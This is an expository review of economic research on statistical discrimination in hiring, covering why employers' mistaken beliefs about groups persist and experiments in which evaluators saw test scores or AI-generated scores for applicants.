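The calculation for hidden identity assumes that a given signal means the same thing in both groups. Suppose instead that employers look for a gap in each applicant's employment history. In group A, 20% of high types and 80% of low types have a gap, so it is a bad sign. In group B, 60% of each type have one, because members mostly lose work for reasons unrelated to skill, such as seasonal layoffs. Half of each group are high types, and employers know this. There is only one job, worth $100 a day when a high type does it.

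Employers who can see the group pay $80 to an A worker with an unbroken work record and $20 to one with a gap. They ignore gaps for B workers and pay them all $50. Both groups average $50. Employers who can't see the group must treat a gap the same way for everyone. If the groups are the same size, they pay $67 for an unbroken record and $36 for a gap. Group B has more gaps, so it averages $48.50 to group A's $51.50. Hiding the group creates this $3 pay difference even though nobody has a mistaken belief about anyone's skill.

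The harm is greater for a small minority. If 90% of applicants come from group A, a gap means roughly what it means in that group, and the difference in average pay grows to $5.40. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) makes the same point about classifiers that ignore group membership. If no single rule suits both groups, a classifier trained to make as few errors as possible overall will suit the majority and make more mistakes about the minority. The paper concludes that the case for group-blind rules may be "fundamentally misguided" if the data about one group are systematically noisier.

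When the French public employment service tried removing names from résumés, participating firms interviewed fewer minority candidates, according to *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015). Employment gaps may explain this result. A summary by J-PAL, a research center that runs randomized trials of public policies, reports that such gaps were more common among the minority applicants and that firms may have overlooked them when they knew who the applicant was (*Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*).

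*Hiring as Exploration* (2024) reports a comparable result for a résumé-screening algorithm that favors applicants whose quality it predicts with less certainty, to gather more information about them. Removing race, ethnicity and gender from its data cut the share of selected applicants who were Black or Hispanic from 24% to 14%, though human recruiters had selected only 10%. With demographic data, the algorithm gave applicants from different groups different amounts of credit for attending a highly ranked school, and Asian applicants got the least. Without those data, it had to give every group the same credit, and the share of Asian applicants it selected rose sharply. However, some of the change occurred because the algorithm favors uncertain cases and could no longer use an applicant's group to estimate uncertainty.

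Blind rules can also favor one group when the groups' actual averages differ. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) simulates a lender that considers only applicants' finances, not their education. Even among people who would have repaid a loan, the lender approves a larger share of the highly educated. The same can happen in hiring when one group has a higher average and its qualified members are generally further above the standard for the job. A noisy test passes them more often than it passes qualified members of the other group, whether or not the employer knows each applicant's group.

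## Why a mistaken belief can survive better information

In the model of Escudé and colleagues, employers keep the same belief about a group however many of its members they test. The obvious objection is that the results would show them their mistake. Suppose employers believe that 25% of a group are high types when the true share is 50%, and they use the 80% test. Out of every 100 applicants they expect 35 to pass: 20 of the 25 supposed high types and 15 of the 75 supposed low types. In fact 50 pass. An employer who kept count could work out the truth from the pass rate:

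share of high types = (share who pass − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2)

A pass rate of 35% gives 25%, and a pass rate of 50% gives 50%.

Employers could also notice that their estimates for individual applicants conflict with their belief that 25% of applicants are high types. They give applicants who pass a 57% chance of being high types and those who fail an 8% chance. Since half of the applicants pass, these estimates average 32%. If employers adopted 32% as their new belief and kept updating it this way, the average would rise to 38%, then 42%, and continue towards 50%.

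The objection does not apply under the second interpretation of the model, in which employers judge the whole group correctly and a researcher picks out a more skilled subgroup. The group as a whole then passes as often as employers expect. But if employers are wrong about the people who apply, something must stop them from learning from the results.

A small employer may keep a mistaken belief because it sees too few applicants to correct it. If 20 people from the group apply, the employer expects 7 to pass and will typically see about 10. Even if its belief were right, it would see 10 or more passes by luck about one time in eight. With 100 applicants, it would see 50 or more by luck less than one time in 500. Large employers and vendors of screening tools process far more applicants than that, so their mistaken beliefs must last for some other reason.

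### Blaming the test

An unexpectedly high pass rate has two possible explanations. The group may contain more high types than employers thought, or the test may be easier for its low types than they thought. An employer who is sure that only 25% of the group are high types can choose the second explanation by supposing that 40% of the group's low types pass, instead of 20%. Out of every 100 members of the group, the employer then expects 20 of the 25 high types and 30 of the 75 low types to pass, for a total of 50, as observed.

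The employer now thinks that 20 of the 50 people who pass are high types, so it puts the chance that someone who passes is a high type at 40% instead of 57%. Of the 50 who fail, it thinks that 5 are high types, or 10%. If the only task is worth $100 a day when a high type does it and nothing otherwise, those who pass earn $40 a day and those who fail earn $10. The group's average pay is therefore $25, the same as before there was a test.

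The calculation works equally well for a perfect test, which shows how much depends on Escudé and colleagues' assumption that employers understand the test.

| | No test | 80% test, trusted | 80% test, blamed | Perfect test, trusted | Perfect test, blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low types whom employers expect to pass | – | 20% | 40% | 0% | 33% |
| Pay of workers who pass | – | $57 | $40 | $100 | $50 |
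| Pay of workers who fail | – | $8 | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Average pay | $25 | $32 | $25 | $50 | $25 |

The average in the "blamed" columns is always $25 because the employer believes before the test that 25 of every 100 applicants are high types. The test only sorts these 25 into those who pass and those who fail. As long as the employer's account of the test correctly predicts the share of applicants who get each result, the estimates still add up to 25. This holds for any number of skill types and any test. The perception-correcting effect in the decomposition is zero because the results match what the employer expected.

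If the firm has several tasks, the test can still raise pay by improving assignment, but blaming the test weakens this effect too. Suppose the firm also has a routine task in which a high type produces $75 and a low type $25. The demanding task is then the better choice for anyone with at least a 50% chance of being a high type. An employer who trusts the 80% test gives the demanding task to people who pass. An employer who blames the test thinks people who pass have only a 40% chance of being high types, and so keeps everyone in the routine task.

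A mistaken belief can last even when the employer is willing to revise it. Suppose an employer believes that a group's mean skill is 90 but sees that its scores average 100. The employer considers two explanations: the group is more skilled than expected, or its scores are inflated. If the employer's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 2 points for the group's mean skill and 4 points for the inflation, Bayes's rule divides the 10-point gap in proportion to the variances, 4 to 16. The employer raises the believed mean to 92 and attributes the other 8 points to inflated scores. Thousands more scores would not change this division, because they would only confirm that the average is 100.

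An employer's suspicion that a group's scores are too high has some basis, since the same evaluation can mean different things in different groups. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) cites studies finding that letters recommending women for medical faculty posts differ systematically from letters for men, and that examiners in India may give lower-caste students unfairly low marks. But unfairly low marks are a reason to raise one's estimate of a candidate, so an employer who assumes that an underestimated group's scores are too high could be wrong about the direction of the error.

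Results on the job can show whether the belief is right. An employer who thinks that 40% of the people who pass are high types expects 4 good workers among 10 such hires and will typically get 8. If the employer were right, 10 hires would include 8 or more good workers only about 1% of the time. So a few hires would weaken the belief more than thousands of scores, provided that the employer makes those hires and can tell how well each person works.

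### Learning only from the people hired

Many employers offer a fixed wage for a job and choose among the applicants. If they think an applicant who passes the screening has an 80% chance of being highly productive if they come from one group and a 40% chance if they come from another, they will always choose the applicant from the first group and never see how the other would have worked out. If pay adjusted fully to what employers expect, they would hire people from the second group at lower pay and soon learn how productive they were.

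Lepage (2024), in *Experience-Based Discrimination*, builds a theory of discrimination on this problem, and it does not need employers to be wrong at the outset. In the fuller account of the model in Lepage (2020), *Endogenous Learning and the Persistence of Employer Biases in the Labor Market*, employers know how productive group A is and are uncertain about group B, but their initial estimate of B is correct. Each employer hires one worker at a time and learns about group B only from the B workers it hires. It revises its belief with the standard formula for bell curves:

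believed mean = (M/u + T/v) / (1/u + K/v)

Here M is the employer's original belief about the mean, and u is the variance that measures its uncertainty about that mean. K is the number of B workers it has hired, T is their total output, and v is the variance of output among workers.

Suppose both groups' true mean is 100, u is 25 and v is 100. An employer whose first hire from group B produces 80 lowers its estimate of the group to 96. At equal wages it now prefers group A, and if it stops hiring from group B, its estimate stays at 96. Another employer's first hire from group B produces 120, so it raises its estimate to 104 and hires from the group again. If its next 19 hires from the group average 100, its estimate falls to 100.8. Underestimates can therefore last while further hiring corrects overestimates, even though both employers reasoned correctly from what they saw.

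A far-sighted employer may hire another B worker even if it expects slightly lower output, because the result will tell it more about the group. Economists call this a bandit problem, after the gambler who must choose between a slot machine with known odds and one with unknown odds. The lower the employer's opinion of the group, the less it expects to gain from the experiment, because a single good result is less likely to change its decision. Lepage shows that each employer stops hiring from group B once its opinion of the group falls below a cut-off. In the long run, the employers that stay above the cut-off learn the truth about the group, and all the others underestimate it. If a quarter of workers belong to group B, three-quarters of employers end up underestimating them.

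A better test reduces the damage. Suppose the employer with the estimate of 96 gives test scores a weight of 0.5. An applicant from group B then needs to score 4 points higher than an applicant from group A to be rated equally. If a better test raises the weight to 0.8, the gap falls to 1 point. The employer will hire from group B more often and so learn more. But in Lepage's *Online Appendix for “Experience-based Discrimination”*, the same trap arises among applicants with any given score, because the employer still has to hire them to find out how good they are.

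Lepage tested the idea on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers first solved puzzles by spotting two letters that differed between two grids. Participants acting as employers then hired one worker in each of 15 rounds, from a group A of 150 workers or a group B of 50, and earned money for every puzzle the worker had solved. The groups had neutral labels, so the employers had no existing stereotypes about them. Employers whose first B hire did badly hired about 0.6 fewer B workers afterwards, and those whose first B hire did well hired about 0.7 more, against an average of 5.3.

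Lepage excluded participants who never revised their beliefs, systematically revised them in the wrong direction, or reported unrealistic beliefs. That makes sense in a test of a theory about rational learning, but it means the results apply to fairly careful employers. The experiment's fifteen rounds are also too few to show whether a false belief would last for years.

What a job reveals about a worker also matters. Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which an employer learns about individual workers either from occasional successes or from occasional failures. When the employer learns from successes, a favored worker who has none soon looks less promising, and the employer tries somebody else. When the employer learns from failures, a favored worker who has none looks better over time, and the employer has no reason to try anyone else. In that case, two workers who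 began almost equal can have very different careers.

### A million workers at an American retailer

Benson and Lepage (2025), in *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, looked for the same pattern in the records of a large American retailer. The records cover about a million workers and more than 27,000 managers from 2009 to 2016. Department managers chose their own staff from shortlists prepared by the personnel office. The main analysis follows 7,615 managers from the first time they hired at the firm.

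Benson and Lepage had no direct measure of most workers' performance, so they counted a hire as a bad experience if the worker quit or lost the job within three months, and as a good one if the worker stayed in the position for a year. Black and white workers had similar records. Within three months, 21% of Black hires and 19% of white hires had left. Black hires stayed 5.6 months on average, and white hires stayed 6.1.

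When a manager's first Black hires all left early, the Black share of that manager's hires fell by about 14% over the next three rounds of hiring and by 5% over the three after that, a little over a year in total. Early departures by white workers had no comparable effect, and neither did good first experiences with workers of either race. In the first round after the early departures, these managers were about 15 percentage points less likely than others to hire any Black worker. After two and a half years, they were still 5 points less likely to have hired any Black worker since the departures.

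Benson and Lepage estimate that managers' first experiences reduced later Black hiring by 7.3%, or about 1,000 workers a year. The estimate is imprecise, and a little under a tenth of the results showed no reduction when the data were repeatedly resampled. The effects of a bad start also faded, which suggests that learning only from hires slows the correction of a false belief but may not prevent it. Over the first three rounds, the reduction in Black hiring was 46% in areas where few Black people lived and 13% elsewhere, though both figures have wide margins of error.

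Two findings count against the rival explanation, prejudice. A manager who disliked Black workers might hire few of them and also drive them out, but managers who took unusually long to hire their first Black worker were no more likely to lose that worker early. Managers who had bad experiences also tended to have better ones later, as they would if they had begun to demand more from Black applicants. Constant prejudice would have kept producing bad results.

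Workers' own choices are an unlikely cause because applicants applied to a central pool and rarely knew which manager would consider them. Referrals are also an unlikely cause, since poor workers would presumably recommend other poor workers and managers' bad experiences would repeat. Store-wide conditions should have affected every manager in a store, but managers responded to their own experiences and not detectably to those of colleagues there, even though colleagues' results were useful evidence about the same pool of applicants.

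The records cannot show what managers believed. A manager who has lost a Black worker might come to dislike Black workers rather than think them less reliable. Benson and Lepage (2022), an earlier draft of *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, attributes the pattern to biased beliefs. The 2025 version groups changes in taste and belief together as "experience effects". Either would explain why managers hired fewer Black workers, but only a mistaken belief would be a misperception as Escudé and colleagues use the term.

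### When every employer sees the same records

Komiyama and Noda show that pooling everybody's hiring records may not be enough to correct mistaken beliefs, even though it lets each manager learn from more than a few hires. In their model, many firms hire one worker each, in sequence, and every firm can see the characteristics of all earlier applicants and the performance of all earlier hires. A firm predicts an applicant's skill by weighting characteristics such as test scores and grades, and it estimates the weights separately for each group. No firm is prejudiced, and the groups are equally skilled.

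The early hires from a minority may, by chance, make its members' characteristics look less valuable than they are. Firms then rate even excellent minority applicants below ordinary majority ones, hire few or none of them, and so never get the data that would correct the estimate. Komiyama and Noda call this "perpetual underestimation".

The relative size of the groups matters a great deal, because an underestimated applicant has to beat the best of the other candidates. Suppose one applicant from each of two groups competes for each job, and firms underrate the second group by one standard deviation of skill. The second group should get half of the jobs but will get about a quarter. If ten applicants from the first group compete with one from the second, the second group should get one job in 11 but will get only about one in 76. Firms therefore get new evidence about the minority very slowly.

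Komiyama and Noda measure regret, the total skill that firms lose compared with always choosing the best candidate. When the groups are the same size, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires. A hundred times as many hires cause only about ten times as much regret, so the average loss per hire shrinks towards zero. When the sizes differ, expected regret grows in proportion to the number of hires, so the average loss does not disappear.

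The model assumes that firms ignore what later firms would learn from their hires. This assumption is reasonable for firms that each make few hires. A single large employer has more reason to experiment, because it will benefit from what it learns.

### When evidence does not count equally

The employers in the models of Lepage and of Komiyama and Noda use their evidence sensibly but do not get enough of it. Real employers may also misuse the evidence they get.

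Underreacting to evidence is the less serious fault in the long run. Benson and Lepage describe a simple learning rule in which an employer moves its belief part of the way towards each new result. An employer that closes a tenth of the gap between its belief and the evidence each year will have closed about half of it after seven years, and nearly all of it eventually. Even employers who undervalue every score, like those Campos-Mercade and Mengel studied, can learn the group's true average by counting the scores.

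Treating good and bad news differently can prevent learning altogether. Suppose half of a group are high types, and an employer hires from it regularly. After a bad hire, the employer reduces its estimate of the share of high types by 20% of its current value. After a good hire, it moves only 10% of the way from its current estimate towards 100%. The two movements balance when

0.5 × 0.1 × (1 − estimate) = 0.5 × 0.2 × estimate

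The employer's belief will go up and down with each hire, but it will average one-third instead of one-half, no matter how many people the employer hires.

Some evidence suggests that people do learn in this lopsided way. Benson and Lepage cite a study by the economist Heather Sarsons, which found that doctors referred fewer patients to female surgeons after a bad experience with one, but did not refer more after a good experience. Managers at the retailer, however, responded to both good and bad experiences in their latest dealings with Black workers, so Benson and Lepage do not think an error in reasoning is needed to explain their results.

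Employers' attitudes may also affect how they use accurate information. *Bias-Motivated Updating in an Online Labor Market* (Rackstraw, 2025) finds that employers' implicit biases, which are associations they may not be aware of, affect how they respond to information about the productivity of Black and white workers. An employer with such biases could have a complete record of a group's results and still keep its earlier belief about the group.

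The setting in which people evaluate candidates may also affect their judgments. Black Enterprise (2026) describes an experiment by Anna Gifty Opoku-Agyeman and Emma Rackstraw on whether a Black supervisor's presence changes how people evaluate Black candidates, and reports that Black leadership could reduce some forms of bias.

In the hiring experiment by Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, most employers did respond to a correction. But the experiment gave them the correct average in a form that was hard to misread. An employer who has to estimate the average from memorable successes and failures has many more chances to get it wrong.

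### Competition from employers who know better

A mistaken belief also creates a business opportunity. If competitors pay $57 a day to people from the underestimated group who pass the 80% test, a firm that knows the truth can hire them for slightly more and get $80 worth of work. The firm should grow, and its competitors should lose these workers, copy it or close. Aigner and Cain relied on this argument when they assumed that employers' beliefs were correct.

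The argument that competition corrects mistaken beliefs requires employers to disagree. Escudé and colleagues assume that all firms share a belief, so no firm sees an opportunity to hire workers whom others undervalue. A shared mistake is plausible if employers rely on the same statistics, stereotype or vendor. In Komiyama and Noda's model, firms make the same mistake because they pool their records. Sharing data gives each firm more evidence, but it also removes the differences of opinion that would let competition correct the mistake.

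For competition to raise a group's pay to the full value of its work, the firms that know better must also have enough jobs. Two such firms would be enough if each could hire everyone, but real firms have a limited number of places. In Lepage's model, each employer can hire only one worker at a time. If group B makes up a quarter of the workforce, all of its members can work for the quarter of employers who think best of it. Even if these employers know the truth, they don't have to pay the full value of the work. They only have to outbid the most optimistic employer that has stopped hiring from the group.

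In Lepage's simulations, a larger group earns less because the market has to place some of its members with employers who think less of it. In Komiyama and Noda's model, the smaller group is at risk instead. The results differ because Lepage's employers have separate opinions, so a small group needs only a few employers who think well of it, while Komiyama and Noda's firms share one opinion, which a small group takes longer to change.

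Lepage also simulated a market in which mistaken employers were more likely to go out of business. He set the exit rate at 2% a year and made it 15% higher for employers who avoided group B. The 15% is labor's share of costs, about 60%, multiplied by group B's 25% share of the workforce. It is a rough estimate of the small harm a firm might suffer from avoiding one group. New employers entered with correct beliefs. Higher exit rates narrowed the wage gap, but some new employers also had bad first experiences and became pessimistic, replacing the mistaken employers who had left.

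Slow job search also protects mistaken employers, as it does prejudiced ones, because workers whom some employers turn away accept lower offers from the rest. An employer that knows the truth can then profit from the group's low pay without raising it, and has no reason to tell its competitors what it knows.

Competition between firms also puts little pressure on hiring managers. At the retailer, managers who began with a bad experience of Black workers later hired as many times as other managers did. Benson and Lepage take this as a sign that the firm did not penalize these managers. If the managers' beliefs cost the firm money, the loss was spread over thousands of departments, and nobody compared one manager's missed hires with another's good ones.

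### What would correct the belief

An employer that has never checked its belief can do so just by comparing each group's pass rate with the rate it expected. The comparison requires enough applicants to rule out chance, and an accurate idea of how often skilled and unskilled people pass.

More scores will not persuade an employer who suspects that the test passes too many low types from one group. The employer needs to know how people with the same score from each group perform in the job. Checking the test's overall accuracy would probably not settle the question, because the figure would be almost the same whether or not the suspicion was justified. Suppose a tenth of applicants belong to the group and a quarter of the group are high types. If 40% of the group's low types passed, the test would be right about 65% of the group's members, but its accuracy for all applicants would fall only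 from 80% to 78.5%.

Employers who have stopped hiring from a group need a reason to start again. In one version of Lepage's experiment, employers received a bonus worth two solved puzzles whenever they hired from group B, and a bad first hire then no longer reduced their later hiring from the group. Komiyama and Noda propose a subsidy that is largest when firms know least about a worker's group and shrinks as they learn. In their preferred version, the government stops paying once firms have enough data, because the normal variety among applicants then leads firms to hire from both groups. The total cost then grows much more slowly than the number of hires. Some hiring algorithms add a similar bonus for candidates whose quality is uncertain.

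Komiyama and Noda also analyze the Rooney Rule, which requires an employer to interview at least one minority candidate for each job. An interview lets an underestimated applicant provide new evidence, but the reserved place may go to a weaker candidate instead of a skilled one from the majority. They think the rule works better as a temporary measure.

Pooling records would help if managers are mistaken for different reasons. Benson and Lepage calculate a 20–25% chance that all of a single manager's first Black hires will leave within three months, but a chance below 1% that this will happen to all four or five managers in a store. They suggest central hiring, hiring several people at once, moving managers between stores, and algorithms trained on many managers' experience. Pooling may not be enough, since Komiyama and Noda's firms also pooled their records. Before relying on an algorithm,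 a firm would have to check that it had hired enough people from the group to train it.

Extra hires won't correct an employer's mistaken belief about a group if the employer gives bad news more weight than good. The firm could instead calculate each group's average performance from its records and give managers the figures, so they don't have to rely on memory. Rackstraw's results suggest that this will work less well on some managers than on others. The firm can avoid this problem by using the figures directly in its hiring rule.

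Competition can correct the market if several employers with accurate beliefs have room to expand and workers can find them easily. Test results that workers could take to any employer would help, because a firm that recognized the workers' value could not keep that information to itself. If all employers share the mistake, or all distrust the test in the same way, competition among them will not reveal the mistake. Someone then has to hire from the group, or measure its skills independently, without expecting to profit.

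## Experiments that gave evaluators test scores or AI scores

Three teams of economists have run experiments in the technology industry to test whether evaluators treat women and men more equally when they see extra scores for each applicant. In all three experiments, evaluators without the scores rated women lower than men. The scores removed most or all of that gap in two of the experiments and made no visible difference in the third.

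The researchers measure the gaps in standard deviations, the usual measure of how spread out ratings are. The gaps were initially between 0.12 and 0.15. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.12 means that the average woman is rated above about 45% of men. The difference matters more at the top, where a cut-off that admits the best-rated 10% of men would admit only 8% of women.

### Guessing programmers' test scores

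Feld, Ip and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Overcoming Gender Barriers in Tech*, advertised a real US programming job for 80 hours at $40 an hour. They then compared how well applicants could program with how well professionals thought they could.

The main sample is 318 applicants, 70 of them women, who took an online test with two coding tasks. Software scored the code from 0 to 100 on whether it worked, how fast it ran, how complex it was, and how closely it followed programming conventions. Women scored 0.06 standard deviations lower than men on average, which could easily be due to chance. Without the applicants who scored zero, women scored 0.06 standard deviations higher.

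Next, 625 people working in technology, about half of them programmers and half HR staff, guessed the scores. Nearly 90% had helped to hire programmers. Each saw profiles of five women and five men, which listed the applicant's first name, education, current work, years of experience and how they had learned to code. More accurate guesses gave participants a better chance of winning a $10 bonus. They knew that the hiring was over and their guesses could not help or harm an applicant, so they had little reason to let dislike of a group affect their guesses.

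Some employers saw only these profiles. Others also saw the applicant's scores on five personality traits or on the five parts of an aptitude test for programmers.

| What employers saw | Women's guessed scores minus men's (standard deviations) | The same, for applicants with similar profiles and scores |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| Profile and personality scores | −0.01 | −0.03 |
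| Profile and aptitude scores | +0.05 | −0.04 |

Only the gaps in the first row are statistically significant. The profile-only gap of 0.12 equals 2.7 points on the test. The gap was larger in the first profile that each employer judged, at 0.19, or 0.39 after adjusting for the rest of the profile. The adjusted gap is larger partly because the women in those first profiles happened to be particularly well educated. At the end, in a cleaner comparison, employers judged one more profile that was identical for everyone except for the name. A woman's name lowered the guess by 0.23.

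The sample included only 70 women, so the test cannot rule out a real gap of 0.12 among programmers in general. But the employers were guessing about these applicants, whose actual gap was smaller, or reversed when the zeros are excluded.

It is less clear that the extra scores corrected a belief by supplying good evidence. The personality scores predicted performance on the coding test and the aptitude scores predicted it only weakly, if at all, yet employers relied more on the aptitude scores. An extra point for cognitive ability, scored out of ten, raised employers' guesses about performance by 0.12 standard deviations, but was associated with actual test scores only 0.06 higher. An extra point for openness, a personality trait scored out of nine, raised their guesses by 0.04 but was associated with actual scores 0.19 higher.

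Feld and colleagues suggest that the effect of a piece of information may depend on whether people think it predicts skill. The bell-curve model from the 1970s supports this. Suppose employers believe that men average 100 and women 90, and they receive a test that does not predict skill, on which both groups average 100. If they wrongly give the test a weight of 0.5, the gap between their average estimates for the two groups falls from 10 points to 5. A narrower gap is therefore not proof of better selection.

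With the aptitude scores, the average error in employers' guesses fell from 34 points to 27. The scores also lowered the guesses, by 0.52 standard deviations for men and 0.35 for women. Employers had probably overrated both groups, and the gap closed because guesses fell more for men. This fits the prediction that better information lowers the pay of an overestimated group, though employers' trust in the scores may have mattered more here than the scores' accuracy.

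Employers who saw scores were also more likely to leave the experiment before finishing. The dropout rate was 4% among those who saw only profiles, 14% among those who saw aptitude scores and 32% among those who saw personality scores. Feld and colleagues calculate how prejudiced the missing employers would have to be to cancel the results. Those in the aptitude group would have to rate women 1.65 standard deviations below men, which is implausible. Those in the personality group would need a gap of 0.38 standard deviations, about twice the average among female employers who saw only profiles. That is unlikely, but the personality result is less secure than the aptitude result.

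### Why the employers were wrong

Female employers accounted for most of the gap. They guessed that women would score 0.19 standard deviations lower than men, while male employers guessed 0.07 lower. The extra scores removed the gap among female employers, but personality scores left the small gap among male employers unchanged.

Feld and colleagues think selection neglect explains part of this. More men than women learn to program, so the average man may well be a better programmer than the average woman, but that is weak evidence about the men and women who apply for programming jobs. They asked employers to compare men and women both in the whole population and among applicants, on a scale from −50 (women much better) to 50 (men much better).

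| | Whole US population | Applicants for this job |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer, all employers | 13.5 | 11.6 |

Employers reduced their answer by only 1.9 points when they turned to the applicants. Male employers reduced it by 2.6 points and female employers by 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The employers' answers are good evidence that they applied a belief about the population to applicants, but weaker evidence about why female employers were harsher. A difference of about two points on a 100-point scale seems too small to explain a gap almost three times as large.

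Two other explanations fit the results less well. Employers spent the same time, about 25 seconds, on women's and men's profiles, so they were not giving women less attention. They also could not have been exaggerating a real difference at the top or bottom of the score range, because the spread of scores was nearly the same for both sexes.

The employers also predicted that colleagues in the same occupation would rate women 0.10 standard deviations lower. Employers who think that everyone shares their opinion have no reason to suspect that they are overlooking undervalued candidates.

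### An AI score beside the application

Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, ran two experiments around a real vacancy for a web developer between November 2021 and February 2022. They used a commercial tool in which applicants type answers to five interview questions. The tool scores each applicant out of 100, based on traits and communication skills it infers from the text. It is older than the large language models that developers now build into screening products.

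The first experiment was about who applies. The researchers invited 726 interested people to answer the questions. They told some that AI would assess the answers and others that a hiring team would, and kept everything else the same.

| Share who finished the application | Told that a hiring team would assess them | Told that AI would assess them |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 69% |
| Men | 60% | 48% |

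Women made up 22% of those who finished in one group and 29% in the other. In a separate survey, women in technology were 12 percentage points more likely to expect bias from human evaluators than from AI, which may explain their response. The theory of Escudé and colleagues doesn't cover this effect because it holds the mix of workers fixed. The effect comes from what applicants expect of a tool and doesn't depend on the scores it produces.

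The second experiment tested the effect of showing evaluators the AI scores. It recruited 507 evaluators from the technology industry, 84% of whom had been involved in hiring. Each rated two women and two men from 0 to 100 on how well they would do the job, knowing that the ratings would help decide which applicants moved on. All evaluators read the applicants' answers and a short profile. One group also saw first names, another saw no names, and the rest saw names and the AI score.

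| | Men's average rating | Women's average rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names shown | 74.5 | 71.6 | 2.9 (0.15 standard deviations) |
| Names shown, with AI score | – | – | 1.1 (0.04) |
| No names | – | – | 0.2 |

The gap nearly disappeared without names, so evaluators were responding to gender rather than to differences in the applications. The 1.1-point gap that remained with the AI score was not statistically significant, but neither was the reduction in the average gap (p = 0.22). The evidence of an effect is stronger among the highest ratings. At the 90th percentile, women were 3 points behind men without the AI score and nearly 5 points ahead with it, a statistically significant change (p = 0.02).

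The results also suggest that beliefs caused the gender gap in ratings. About 40% of evaluators said in a survey that men in the US population were clearly better at web development. These evaluators rated women 5.6 points below men without the AI score, but almost equally with it. The other evaluators showed no significant gap either way. Because evaluators took the survey after rating the applicants, some may have adjusted their stated beliefs to match their ratings.

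The AI score may have narrowed the gender gap because evaluators averaged it with their own ratings. The AI gave low marks, 31 on average, and evaluators who saw them lowered their average rating from 73 to 56, about 40% of the way to the AI's. The AI scored women 32 on average and men 30, while evaluators' own ratings favored men by 2.9 points. Giving the evaluators' ratings a weight of 60% and the AI's 40% would leave a gap of 0.9 points in men's favor. The actual gap was 1.1.

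Evaluators could have produced this result just by moving their ratings partway toward the score on the screen, and they might have done the same with a less accurate score. Avery and colleagues had no measure of the applicants' web development skill, so they can't show that the ratings became more accurate or that the tool was right to give men and women nearly equal average scores.

### How biased could the tool be?

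Avery and colleagues combined the two experiments to estimate how AI would change the mix of candidates at each rating level. With AI at both stages, the share of women rose by 30% in the middle of the ratings and by 160% at the 90th percentile. The second percentage is so large because few women were there to begin with. The share rose by 7.7 percentage points, which implies a change from roughly 5% to 12 or 13%. The whole increase in the middle came from who finished the application, while most of the increase near the top came from how evaluators rated people.

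They then asked what would happen if the AI scores were biased against women by 10%, 25%, 50% or 100%. Women did worse than without AI only when the bias was at least 25%, and only in the very highest ratings. Around the middle of the ratings, more women remained than without AI, even with a bias of 100%.

This tolerance depends heavily on the extra women who finished their applications when they expected AI. The calculation assumes that applicants never learn of the bias and that evaluators keep giving the score the same weight. It would not apply to an employer who gave recruiters AI scores without telling applicants.

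For that employer, the weights above suggest a much smaller margin. If evaluators give the AI score a weight of 40%, the gap in their ratings returns to 2.9 points once the AI rates women 2.9 points below men. With the men's average at 30, this would mean cutting the women's average from 32 to about 27, or by 15%. The figure is rough because the effect on average ratings was imprecisely estimated.

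### Practice interviews on video

Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre (2024), in *Decoding Gender Bias*, studied an online platform where programmers practice for job interviews. Two users meet by live video and take turns interviewing each other. One solves a coding problem in an editor that both can see, and the other then rates the code, problem solving, communication, likability and suitability for hiring.

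In about 60,000 of these interviews, women received ratings 0.12 standard deviations lower than men for both code quality and problem solving, but equal ratings for communication. Unlike in Feld's experiment, male and female evaluators were equally harsh.

In July 2017, the platform began to add a button that ran automated "unit tests" to check whether the code ran without errors and gave correct answers. Both users saw the results before the ratings. The platform randomly gave the button to some new pairs, and anyone later matched with a user who had it received it too. By late October, everyone had it.

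The tests contained relevant information. Amer and colleagues matched users to online career records and found that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of test results was associated with a 4.5% higher starting salary, estimated from job titles. But only 71% of those with the button pressed it or had a partner who did.

| Effect of having the button on ratings (standard deviations) | Men | Women |
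|---|---|---|
| Code quality | +0.16 | +0.09 |
| Problem solving | +0.22 | +0.19 |

Ratings rose for both sexes, slightly more for men. Women still received lower ratings for code and problem solving than men whose code did equally well on the tests, though the gap was about half as large among people whose code passed every test.

To find out whether the code itself explained this, the researchers asked computer science students to rate 456 solutions from the platform, with no video. Each student judged four solutions, two by men and two by women. For half, the student saw a first name and an avatar that showed the coder's gender, and for the other half, only an initial.

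Evaluators rated women's code 0.03 standard deviations higher than men's without names and 0.06 higher with names. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. When the same code was rated on the platform, women's had received lower ratings than men's, so neither code quality nor simply knowing the coder's gender seems to explain that gap.

### Were false beliefs behind the interview gap?

Amer and colleagues conclude from the first experiment that false beliefs did not cause the gap. They argue that if evaluators wrongly thought women wrote worse code, better evidence should have narrowed the gap, but it did not.

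Ratings rose for both men and women, which suggests that evaluators had been underestimating both. This resembles an earlier example in which employers underestimated two equally skilled groups, a better test raised both groups' pay, and the pay gap still grew. Under the theory, false beliefs can therefore survive this test, but only in certain circumstances.

If evaluators underestimate both sexes in the bell-curve model, the gap persists only if they also give the evidence a different weight for men and women. Suppose true average skill is 100 for both sexes, but evaluators believe it is 95 for men and 90 for women. If the tests raise the weight on evidence by 0.4 for men and by 0.2 for women, each group's average estimate rises by 2 points and the gap stays the same. Amer and colleagues consider this possibility in an appendix and find that men and women received similar problems, so the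 tests were about equally hard and revealing for both. But the link between test results and later salaries came mainly from men. The estimate for women is imprecise, but evaluators may also have taken women's good results less seriously.

In the model with two skill types, the weights can differ without any further assumption. But about 82% of the platform's users passed the unit tests. If 82% of each sex were high types, a better test would still narrow the gap unless evaluators thought that fewer than about 30% of women were high types. Evaluators would have to be very pessimistic to believe that about people who were practicing for programming interviews.

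The experiment may also have been too small to detect a change. Based on the separate estimates for men and women, the gap in code ratings could have narrowed by as much as 0.10, which would have removed most of it, or widened by as much as 0.24.

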